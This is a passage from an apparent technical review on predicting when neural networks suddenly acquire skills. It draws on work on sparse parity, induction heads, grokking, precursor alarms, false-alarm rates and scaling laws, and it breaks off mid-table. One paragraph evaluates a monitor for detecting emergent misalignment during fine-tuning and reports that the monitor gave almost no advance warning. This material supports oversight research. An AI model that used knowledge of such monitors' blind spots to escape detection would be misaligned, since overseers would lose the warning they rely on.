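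Researchers often study such waits with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each input is a string of n bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The learner has to work out which k bits matter. A learner that has found all but one of them still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

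With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible subsets. About 20 examples contain enough information to identify the right one, since each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. The difficulty is computational. A statistical-query learner receives only slightly inaccurate averages over the data, which is roughly what gradient training provides. With n bits, k of them relevant, it needs on the order of nᵏ queries. If k is 3, doubling n multiplies the number of queries by eight. Making one more bit relevant multiplies it by about n.

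Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of small network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. In almost every design, accuracy stayed at chance for most of the run and then rose quickly to 100%.

Training might seem to wander at random until it stumbles on the right bits, but Barak and colleagues show that it makes steady progress. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient is slightly stronger for the relevant bits than for the others, even at the starting weights. Each step therefore enlarges the relevant weights a little, which in turn strengthens the gradient. In an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each relevant weight w grows in proportion to the product of the other k − 1:

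$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}$$

For k = 3 and a starting weight w₀, the solution is

$$w(t) = \frac{w_0}{1 - w_0 t}$$

The weight shoots up as t approaches 1/w₀. It has only doubled halfway to that time, but it reaches ten times its starting value after 90% of the time and a hundred times after 99%. The network's answers are mostly noise until the relevant weights outgrow the combined effect of all the others. Barak and colleagues proved that, for three or more relevant bits and long strings, this network's error is at least 49% for almost the whole run.

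The same equation shows that the timing of an abrupt change can be easy to predict. It is equivalent to 1/w = 1/w₀ − t, so 1/w falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the jump. Anyone who knew which weight to track could extend the line to find when the jump would happen. If the starting weight were 1% larger, the jump would come only about 1% sooner. Ordinary networks are messier, but Barak and colleagues found hidden progress in them too. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually while accuracy was flat.

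### When partial solutions help

Learning is much faster if the data reward partial solutions. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets built from the same four variables, each equal to +1 or −1 and hidden among d variables in total:

$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

The product on the left is a sparse parity, so the network has to find all four variables at once. The sum on the right is a staircase. Its first term reveals z₁, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on.

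Abbe and colleagues measure the difference by the leap, L, which is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. L is 4 for the product and 1 for the staircase. The number of training steps grows roughly as d to the power L − 1, or as d itself if L is 1. With d = 100 variables, and ignoring constants, the staircase takes about 100 steps and the product about a million.

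Targets with several leaps produce several plateaus. In one experiment, the terms added one, four, four and five new variables in turn, and the error dropped separately for each term, with long flat stretches between drops. The researchers proved their rule for certain targets and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, but for ordinary training it remains a conjecture supported by experiments.

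These results may explain why problems of intermediate difficulty helped Allen-Zhu's small models. They also suggest that the same skill can appear gradually when the training data contains the intermediate steps and abruptly when it doesn't.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

The pair of heads that copies repeated text has a similar structure. The induction head uses marks left by the previous-token head, so it can't work until those marks exist, and the marks do little for copying until the induction head uses them.

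Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture to do the first head's job, so that a single head could find a token by the one before it. One-layer models, which otherwise never learn to make much use of earlier text, then learned to do so, and deeper models learned sooner than usual.

When ordinary models form induction heads during training, some of their predictions get worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

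Singh, Moskovitz, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held selected parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training and identified three interacting subcircuits behind the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves that the three numbers behind the pair in its simplified model always grow in the same order, and that the total wait grows with the square of the context length.

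That seems to contradict the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which gives an earlier date for longer sequences. The results probably differ because the simplified model gets feedback on only one answer per sequence, while a language model gets feedback on every token, so a longer sequence gives the language model more chances to learn from repeats.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) looked for the same all-or-nothing structure in seven capabilities of Pythia models. Removing one component left a median of 17% of the capability, whereas 50–83% would have remained if the other components had still contributed their share. Removing a random attention head had no effect. This is good evidence that the finished mechanisms need all their parts, but weaker evidence about how they formed, because a model may come to depend on a part it did not need at first.

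### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but starts answering new ones correctly only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000.

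The researchers then worked out how the finished network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds the angles. It does this at five frequencies, like five clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. They used this to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only those five frequencies, so it falls as the clock method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the output lacks those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on them.

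| Steps | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, but the network did not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised answers faded and test loss suddenly dropped |

The general method had therefore formed before the test score improved. Weight decay drove the change because it shrinks the weights, and the clock method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply, so memorisation explains the delay between the two scores but not all of the abruptness.

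Hidden progress of this kind doesn't automatically give a forecast. The researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network and then applied the measures to earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this order as typical. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### What happens during a loss plateau

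In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output was a copy of the first number. The network learned this easy part quickly, then stopped improving. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the output that followed, and its internal representations of different positions had become almost identical.

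Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention going to the correct numbers rose noticeably. To test whether attention controlled the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions during training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. A network that started with its attention weights already trained had no real plateau, while one that started with its other layers already trained still had one.

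Baherwani and colleagues found the same bottleneck in their artificial task with 16 rules, each a sparse parity (the parity of three bits out of 16). The loss fell in steps as the network learned one rule after another. When the researchers added the correct pattern to the attention scores, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. In these tasks, then, most of the delay comes from learning which inputs to attend to.

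Gopalani and Hu also saw repetitive outputs and near-identical representations early in the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo. These signs are easy to measure, but they don't indicate which skill will come next. Attention to the correct positions is a more specific sign, but measuring it requires knowing the solution.

### Two kinds of phase transition

Physicists call an abrupt change in the state of a system a phase transition, and they distinguish two kinds. Both can be pictured using a landscape of possible states, where the lowest point is the most stable state. In a first-order transition, such as water freezing, the landscape has two separate valleys. One slowly deepens until it is lower than the other, and the most stable state jumps to it. In a second-order transition, such as iron becoming magnetic as it cools, a single valley flattens and its lowest point moves away continuously.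 The flattening makes the system fluctuate more, which can serve as a warning of the transition.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues found both kinds in a one-layer network that learns to output the previous token at each position. Most language models use softmax attention, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With softmax and fewer than about 300 training sequences, the network attended equally to every token. Above that number, the favoured pattern switched abruptly to attending to the previous token, and the loss dropped sharply.

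With linear attention, which uses the scores directly, the network learned the previous-token pattern gradually instead. At first it did not use the context. It then went through a second-order transition, and by 100 sequences it attended to all tokens equally. The previous-token pattern began to appear at about 300 sequences and was sharp by 800, a gradual change that physicists call a crossover.

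This scale counts training sequences, not training steps, and each point is a separate network trained to the end. The theory gives the attention pattern that the data and the network's built-in preferences favour, "separately from whether an optimizer reaches it". Similarly, the freezing point of water isn't enough to predict when a particular drop will freeze, because water can stay liquid well below that temperature.

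Lavie and colleagues go too far in concluding that the onset of copying under softmax is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". Their own formula predicts the threshold, which grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of length L, and its predictions matched the trained networks across a range of lengths and vocabulary sizes. Their result also provides little evidence about signals within a single run. Gopalani and Hu saw similar hidden progress in softmax networks while the loss was flat.

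Dong disputes the same conclusion, citing successful forecasts of induction heads from their precursor, the previous-token head. But the network that Lavie and colleagues studied learns the previous-token head itself. The forecasts Dong cites use that head to predict when the full pair will form, so they don't show that anyone can predict when the previous-token head will form.

### Thresholds in the data mix

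A model may also gain a capability only once the share of training data that teaches it passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and tested how many facts the models memorised. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. With the mix fixed, recall also jumped at a certain model size. The jumps remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers.

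Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model trained on each one about 3,000 times still recalled almost none of them.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training spends wherever it reduces the loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the mix and p the frequency of each fact within them. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A·M^(−α), plus a constant. An extra unit of capacity is better spent on the biographies when

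$$r\,p > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

As the model grows, devoting more capacity to web text helps less and less, until the biographies become worth learning. The facts in them are about equally valuable, so they all become worth learning at about the same model size.

The explanation implies that discarding some of the biographies can make a model learn more, because the rest then appear more often. The researchers confirmed this. In one experiment, the model recalled about 40% of the full set of facts when they kept 56% of the biographies, but recall fell back almost to zero when they kept 62.5%.

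These thresholds are sharp, but developers can predict them. The formula implies that the minimum frequency for learning a fact falls as a power of model size. The fitted exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. But real data are more varied than invented biographies, and different facts may have different thresholds.

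Another explanation, from Dong, is that the threshold is the point where a circuit forms faster than other training erodes it. Copying circuits formed in none of 12 runs of a 70-million-parameter model when repeated passages made up 26% of the data or less, but they formed in four of five runs at 28%. In a smaller test network, an existing circuit disappeared within 200 steps once its training examples stopped. Both explanations imply that a developer should track the share of relevant data, since the total amount can be misleading.

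### Memoryless and accumulating waits

A forecaster can't tell when a capability will appear just from knowing that the model has crossed a threshold. The timing depends on whether the wait is memoryless or builds on earlier progress.

A wait is memoryless if the chance of arrival in the next step is the same however long the run has already lasted. If the mean wait is τ, the probability that the capability is still absent at step t is

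$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

A 90% interval for the date runs from −τ ln 0.95 to −τ ln 0.05, or from about 0.05τ to 3τ. If τ is 10,000 steps, the interval is 500 to 30,000 steps. A team that has already waited 20,000 steps faces the same range again, counted from that point. Knowing τ exactly would not narrow the range either.

Now suppose that the model must complete m equal stages in turn, each of them memoryless with a mean of τ/m. The random delays partly cancel out, so the total is more predictable:

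| Stages | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.05τ to 3.0τ |
| 10 | 32% | 0.54τ to 1.57τ |
| 100 | 10% | 0.84τ to 1.17τ |

A forecaster who can see how many stages are complete can also update the predicted date as training goes on. When progress is smooth, as in the equation for sparse parity, the forecaster can calculate the date directly from the current state.

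Arrival times from many runs give a first indication of whether a wait is memoryless or accumulating, because memoryless waits produce many early arrivals and accumulating ones almost none. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million short runs on sparse parity, which fits accumulation. Howe's thirty copying models also fit accumulation, since they all succeeded between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If their waits had been memoryless with the same average, the earliest success would probably have come within a few hundred steps and the latest after more than 20,000.

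A wide spread is harder to interpret. The scattered dates in Pythia could come from memoryless waits, or each seed could have its own fixed date. Researchers can separate these explanations by training copies with the same starting weights on different batches. Barak and colleagues did this for sparse parity and found that the copies succeeded at similar times, so the starting weights largely set the date.

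A stronger test would be to copy a run at several points along its plateau and train each copy on new batches. If later copies take less time to leave the plateau, progress is accumulating. If the remaining time is the same at every point, the wait is memoryless.

Widening a network is another way to test whether its parts search independently at random. If they did, doubling the number of parts would halve the wait. Barak and colleagues found that extra width soon stopped helping, but Dong found some tasks where the wait was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attention heads and also close to memoryless.

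Dong trained networks from 60 random seeds on each version of an artificial task. On easy versions, the time a network took to learn the task varied by only about 7%, as if it had to complete some 200 stages. On the hardest versions, the waits were nearly memoryless after an initial delay, meaning that the time a network had already trained said little about how much longer it would need. Dong suggests that the weak signal is clear enough in large batches for progress to build up, while in small batches noise hides it. This could reconcile the two sets of results, but the evidence comes from one researcher's experiments on small networks, some of which solved the task by an unintended shortcut.

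Many real skills may combine both kinds of wait. Parts that are useful on their own could accumulate first, leaving a final step that depends on chance. In Dong's parity experiments, networks with three parts left to learn took a median of about 4,600 to 6,200 steps, whether the full task had three, four or five parts. The uncertainty on each figure was large. If the pattern holds more widely, counting the missing parts would help a forecaster estimate τ but not the date.

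The current weights and future training batches may determine when a model gains a capability even if the wait is memoryless. A memoryless wait is therefore an intrinsic limit on prediction only if disturbances too small to remove also change the timing.

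## Dating a coming change from signals inside the model

If progress towards a skill builds up inside a model before the skill appears, measuring that progress should show how far off the skill is. Researchers have found many signals of this kind, but usually by studying a change after they knew it had happened. A real forecast has to be recorded before the change, and the forecasting method also has to be tested on runs where the skill never appears.

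### How to make and score a forecast

Howe argues that indicators without such tests are "weather lore, not weather forecasting", and follows a stricter procedure, here for the copying skill that induction heads perform:

1. Define the event as a fixed level of performance. The skill counts as present once a model has a copy advantage of at least 2 nats in two evaluations in a row. That means, roughly, that it gives repeated tokens seven times the probability it would otherwise give them.
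2. Choose a precursor that helps to produce the skill. Copying needs a head that attends to the previous token, and that head forms first.
3. Fix the alarm threshold using only some of the runs. The alarm comes when the head's previous-token score reaches 0.10.
4. Measure the lead time from alarm to event, and the share of false alarms among runs where the event never happens.
5. Freeze and publish every number in the rule before the next runs exist.
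6. Score the rule once on those new runs.

The first step uses a fixed level because Howe had previously dated events to when a run reached half of its own best score, and this failed twice. In one Pythia model, a late outlier raised the best score and so moved the date.

False alarms matter most when the skill is rare. Suppose 10% of runs gain it, and a rule gives an alarm in 95% of those runs and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, the rule would give 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about a third of its alarms would be false. To measure the false-alarm rate, Howe made runs that could not learn to copy. Ten used the same artificial language without repeated passages, and five used models with one layer, which is too few for the pair of heads.

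### Thirty runs and two blind tests

In all thirty ordinary runs, the precursor alarm went off 825 to 1,125 steps before the skill appeared, with a median of 975. The alarm and the loss rule ranked the runs by when the skill appeared equally well, each with a correlation of 0.977. But the loss rule gave almost no warning and was once 25 steps late, even though its threshold was chosen in hindsight. The precursor alarm did not go off in any of the fifteen blocked runs.

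Howe used half of the thirty seeds to measure how far the true date strayed from "alarm plus 975 steps", and made the forecast interval wide enough to cover 90% of new runs. Howe then ran two blind tests of the frozen rule. In the first, which used wider models and rarer repeats, the 300-step interval contained the true date in all ten runs. In the second, which used a new artificial language, it contained the true date in nine of ten. Six more blocked runs produced no false alarms. The samples are small, so even after ten successes in ten runs, the true coverage could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

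The waits after the alarm were far too regular to be memoryless. If they had been memoryless with a mean of 975 steps, only about 11% would have fallen between 825 and 1,125 steps, but all thirty did. Once the first head had formed, the second formed after a fairly consistent delay.

Most of the variation between seeds arose before the alarm. The skill's arrival dates spanned 1,750 steps, while the waits after the alarm differed by at most 300, so the alarm dates must have spanned at least 1,450. The rule doesn't predict when the precursor will form. Until it forms, the forecaster learns only that the skill is probably not about to arrive, which still helps a team decide whether training can safely continue for another few hundred steps.

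### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The fixed delay of 975 steps survived the blind tests because neither change altered the pace of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and skill grew 2.27 times. Halving the batch size made it grow 2.35 times. Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the event, which gives the rule

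$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe then fixed the interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate. In all five runs, the change came within that interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

The ratio works for more recipes, but its forecasts are less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500, more than four times as wide as the original one. For the original recipe, this is only a little better than quoting the range of dates across seeds. The rule is more useful for a recipe whose pace nobody has measured. The five test ratios were also close enough to suggest that a narrower interval might work. Howe has no tested explanation for why the alarm comes when a sixth of the wait remains.

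### How the rules failed

The first blocked runs were an easy test. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in them anyway and cause false alarms, but it never formed because it had no use in a language without repeats. Howe then built a second language in which knowing the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats. All ten blocked runs in that language set off the alarm, at steps between 650 and 4,400.

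A combined rule gives an alarm only if, at the same evaluation, the head has formed and copying has begun to improve slightly. It produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In ten runs that learned to copy, its alarms came in the same order as copying did, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Ordinary text probably resembles the misleading language more than the first one, because attending to the previous token helps with so much of it. The simple rule will therefore probably give false alarms on real language models that form the head but can't learn to copy.

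Howe's earlier work on grokking, which covered 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, found more serious failures. On new seeds under familiar conditions, a rule combining several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised. When Howe applied rules tuned on ordinary runs to runs with altered training, a rule based on the overall size of the weights gave a median of zero steps' warning, and the combined rule also failed. The combined rule had kept false alarms low by relying on background features of the run, and the altered training changed those features.

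Thresholds tuned on arithmetic did not work for digits, nor did thresholds tuned on digits work for arithmetic. In one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising. A signal can therefore show that a model has many parts of a skill without showing that it will gain the rest.

### Dong's rate equation

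Dong tries to derive the timing from a theory of how circuits form. The theory treats a circuit like a crystal that has to nucleate, and gives the rate of formation as

$$J = N \times \nu \times \sigma(c) \times e^{-\beta K} - D$$

N is the number of sites where the missing parts could form, such as attention heads not yet used for something else, and ν is how often training attempts to form them. The drive σ(c) depends on the share c of training data that rewards the skill, and is zero when c is below a threshold. K is the number of parts that must form together, and β sets how much each one adds to the difficulty. D is the rate at which other training destroys a partly formed circuit.

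Each extra part in a circuit multiplies the wait by e^β. This factor was more than 11 in Dong's artificial parity task but only about 1.26 in Pythia (β of about 0.23). Dong takes the difference to mean that training a real language model isn't a blind search for a whole circuit, because some parts are useful on their own and form early.

If the precursor has one part, the full circuit has K, and the other factors are equal, the average waits should differ by a ratio of

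$$C = e^{\beta(K-1)}$$

Dong measured a ratio of 1.241 for induction heads in five Pythia models and used it to predict the date in six others. All six predictions fell within the 25% margin set in advance, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, a model from another family, had a ratio of 1.244. Both ratios are close to Howe's 1.19, but the two researchers used different thresholds, so the agreement may be partly luck.

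The test of the six models is weaker than it looks, because simpler forecasts might also have passed it. Predicting that the skill would arrive at the same time as its precursor would have been about 19% early, which is also within the margin. Howe found that five Pythia models of different sizes all changed at about the same token count, as expected from their shared batch size and sequence length. A single date copied from the first five models might therefore have worked well for the others without any examination of their internals. Dong compares the precursor with 200 random heads, which gave a much larger error of 42.5%, but a fixed date would have been a harder baseline to beat.

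Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a team could not always have made this forecast in advance. In one model that Howe measured, the previous-token score was 0.37 at step 512, and the copying skill was present at step 1,000. Dong dates the precursor to when its score passes 0.5, so in such a model the date depends on a checkpoint that already has the skill. A team could still have made Dong's simpler forecast in advance, because it uses only one attention score at step 512. All six of those predictions also had errors within 25%, with a median of 12.8%.

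The derivation doesn't fully explain why the method works. It assumes memoryless waits, and when waits are memoryless, a ratio of their averages is a poor guide to any one run. Dong suggests that the stages within a run share a pace, and the lengths of successive stages correlated at 0.89 in some runs trained from scratch. A run that is slow to form the first part is then slow to form the next, so the ratio stays steady.

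The full equation also forecast the waits for three untried combinations of settings. The errors were 1.3% and 8.4% for two of them, but 112% for the one nearest the data threshold, the point where a skill first becomes possible.

### A falling loss can hide a lost chance

A long wait may mean that a skill is close, or that the model can no longer learn it. Dong took a Pythia model with 70 million parameters that could not yet copy and trained it on plain text for different lengths of time before switching to a mix rich in repeated passages. With no plain text first, copying formed about 500 steps after the switch. With 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,100 steps. With 3,600, it did not form in the next 4,400 steps.

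During that waiting period, the loss on held-out text fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, so training would have looked healthy to a developer watching the loss. Inside the model, the attention heads had become fixed in other patterns. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability to learn copying in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they pass on restored it in none.

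Models that had lost the ability to learn the skill could sometimes recover. Raising the share of repeated passages above about 70% brought the skill back in most runs. Larger models stayed able to learn it for longer, more than 8,000 steps at 410 million parameters. But because models can lose the ability to learn a skill, a forecaster can't infer from a falling loss that a missing skill will still appear.

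### Why the claims about predictability seem to conflict

Dong calls these forecasts "a direct counterexample" to two other papers. Baherwani and colleagues say that capabilities arise randomly, meaning that models of the same size learn a skill at different steps depending on the seed. This claim applies to a forecaster who knows the training recipe but nothing about the individual run. Baherwani and colleagues also found that later attention patterns could produce a skill in an earlier checkpoint, which suggests where to look for a signal.

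The variance of an arrival date T splits into a part that a signal S explains and a part that remains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[T \mid S]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid S)\big]$$

Baherwani and colleagues describe the total variance on the left, while Howe measures the last term. In the thirty copying models, knowing the alarm date cut the range of dates for the change from 1,750 steps to 300. If the two distributions have a similar shape, only about 3% of the variance remains. A precursor can therefore make the date predictable even when it varies randomly between runs of the same recipe.

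Lavie and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is "no precursor signal" before copying begins in softmax attention. But the event they study is the formation of the previous-token head, the precursor that Howe and Dong start from.

| Study | What the forecaster knows | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Batch size and sequence length | Induction heads start to form | Roughly predictable for each recipe |
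| Baherwani and colleagues | Recipe, but not the seed | One run learns a skill | Date varies between runs |
| Howe | Strength of the previous-token head so far | That run learns to copy | Interval of 300 steps |
| Dong | One attention score at step 512 | Induction heads form in a new model | Median error of 12.8% |
| Lavie and colleagues | Behaviour with less data | Previous-token pattern forms | No warning |

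Aoyama and colleagues' work is better evidence than Dong's against the claim of intrinsic unpredictability. Their formula predicts, before training begins, when induction heads will start to form in softmax models. Because the previous-token head has to form first, the formula also gives a rough latest date for that head.

They can also predict, from the data alone, whether induction heads will form. They trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying two quantities. Frequency is how often a token comes up again after an earlier appearance in the same passage, and reliability is how often the same token then follows it. When frequency was 10%, the heads formed at a reliability of 30% or more but not at 20% or less. The fitted boundary was

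$$\text{reliability} \approx 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

A developer could use this to tell whether a model will learn the skill from a given dataset, but not to explain why one seed learns it faster than another.

These results are compatible, although Lavie and colleagues stated theirs too broadly. Settling the rest of the dispute would require forecasting when the previous-token head itself will form in each training run, from measurements made before it begins to form.

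### When nobody knows which circuit to watch

Howe's forecasts cover one skill in two-layer models. Dong studied seven capabilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but predicted the timing in advance only for induction heads. Both knew which head to watch because others had already worked out the mechanism.

Dong partly automates that step. A program takes a checkpoint from just after a skill has appeared, removes attention heads one at a time to find those the skill depends on, and then checks earlier checkpoints to see which of them formed first. The program found the known circuits in 10 of 11 cases. It needs a model that already has the skill, so it could help with a larger model only if a smaller one gained the skill first. It also needs a checkpoint from soon after the skill appears, because by the end of training, the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had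 spare copies of the copying circuit, and removing any single head no longer did much harm.

Even a correct precursor may not show when, or whether, a model will gain a skill. Dong tracked a more complex skill, learning new labels from a few examples in the prompt, which appeared well after induction heads. It took about 12,400 steps in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and about 3,900 in the 410-million one. The 70-million model formed induction heads but never learned the skill, so a rule that predicted the skill from those heads would have been wrong for that model.

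The alternative is a generic signal that needs no knowledge of the circuit. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways the weights can change near their current values without raising the loss much. Howe reports that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it to identify stages of training after they had happened. Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed spectral warnings, based on how variation spreads across directions, but reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. Howe's own spectral signal at first seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead. In a confirmation test it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be mostly detecting the researcher's changes to training.

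Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, offers a signal based on whether the order of training batches matters. Take one step on batch A and then one on batch B, and call the resulting weights θ_AB. Start again, reverse the order, and call the result θ_BA. The commutator defect is the distance between them, scaled by the sizes of the two steps:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

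Here g is the gradient on a batch and η is the step size. If the gradients don't change as the weights move, the order of the steps makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu tested the defect as a warning signal on two tasks, turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The defect triggered an alarm when it exceeded both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. In nearly every run that grokked, the alarm came before grokking, and training that suppressed the related weight changes delayed or prevented grokking.

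However, the alarm is a poor guide to the date of grokking. In three bracket runs with the same learning rate, it came at step 200 each time, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two command runs with the same settings and an alarm at step 1,500, grokking came at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Xu's formula relating lead time to the grokking date fits the command task very well, but partly because lead time is defined as the grokking date minus the alarm date. The alarm nearly always came early, so the two quantities are almost the same. A forecaster doesn't know the grokking date, so can't use the formula directly.

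The defect could also give false alarms. In earlier arithmetic experiments, it grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, which is within the 10- to 1,000-fold range for runs that did. A spectral measure, the concentration of weight changes in one direction, did worse than the defect. It began to fall before grokking on the bracket task but kept rising through grokking on the command task.

Other generic signals detect a disturbance without identifying a skill. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracks a measure of how close a network is to a branching point in its dynamics. When an image network was switched to very small batches, the measure departed from its normal path within 25 batches, before the change in loss could be distinguished from noise. The network then got better at grouping images, so the departure did not indicate harm. The paper notes that the lead times rely on thresholds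 chosen afterwards and one seed per condition.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, did count false alarms when they tried to predict sudden spikes in a small transformer's loss from the loss record alone. A rule based on the record's complexity gave advance warning of 22 of 23 spikes, and a rule based on a simple measure of its roughness caught all 23. Each rule gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. At that rate, a rule for predicting the copying skill would give one or two false alarms in a typical run of Howe's before the skill arrived.

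A monitor can also raise few false alarms and still give no time to act. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) evaluates a monitor for detecting when a model begins to misbehave broadly during fine-tuning. The monitor's false-positive rate was 2.0%, but its median lead was zero steps. Of 24 alarms, four came before the change, 16 at the same step, and four after it.

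For large models, Howe thinks the most useful next step is to build a library of training runs in which the model is deliberately kept from learning a given capability, because a developer with only one flagship run cannot measure false alarms. This was easy to do for copying, since removing repeated passages from the training data removes the reason to learn it. For a dangerous capability, the developer would first have to find out which training data teach it.

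## Forecasting large models from small ones

Developers can use a precursor inside a model as a warning only after training has started. Before then, they have to decide how large a model to train and which safeguards to prepare, knowing only the large run's recipe. So they train a series of smaller models with nearly the same recipe and extrapolate from the results.

Forecasts from small models have long worked better for loss than for capabilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, pointed out that developers could predict a model's loss over a broad range of text, but not its specific capabilities or outputs. The paper argues that predictable loss encourages rapid development, while unpredictable capabilities and outputs make the consequences of releasing a model hard to foresee.

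A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that developers could sometimes forecast both. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute, and its success rate on a selection of coding problems from runs that used at most a thousandth.

### From compute to loss to score

Many of these forecasts take two steps. The first is a scaling law for the loss:

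$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is the compute used in training, and L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%.

The second step converts the loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve:

$$y(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

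Here b is the lowest score, such as the score from guessing, and a is how far the score can rise above it. The score is halfway through that rise when the loss equals L₀, and k sets how steep the curve is.

The loss threshold of about 2.2 that Du and colleagues reported for four tasks in 2024 is a version of the second step. A developer who trusts that figure can calculate the compute at which the next model will start to improve on those tasks. But Du and colleagues found the threshold from models that had already crossed it, so the method can't predict when a capability that no model has shown yet will appear.

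A loss threshold also applies only to the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models reached good scores on a question-answering test at a higher loss on C4 text than the C4 models did, but at a lower loss on computer code.

### How errors grow with distance

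Suppose that the fitted loss curve is right at some compute C₀ within the range of the small runs, but that the exponent is wrong by δα. The relative error in the reducible loss R at a larger compute C is then roughly

$$\left|\frac{\delta R}{R}\right| \approx \delta\alpha \,\ln\frac{C}{C_0}$$

The error grows with the logarithm of the factor by which compute is extrapolated, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If δα is 0.002, extrapolating a hundredfold gives an error of 0.002 × ln 100, or about 0.9%. With a reducible loss of 1 nat (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), that is about 0.009 nats.

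How much this changes the score depends on where the model is on the S-shaped curve. If scores run from 0 to 1, the slope at a score p is k·p(1 − p). With a steepness of 20 per nat, the slope is 5 per nat at the midpoint, so an error of 0.009 nats moves the score by about 5 percentage points. Near the floor it makes almost no difference:

| Extrapolation in compute | Error in reducible loss | Error in a score near 50% | Error in a score near 1% |
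|---|---|---|---|
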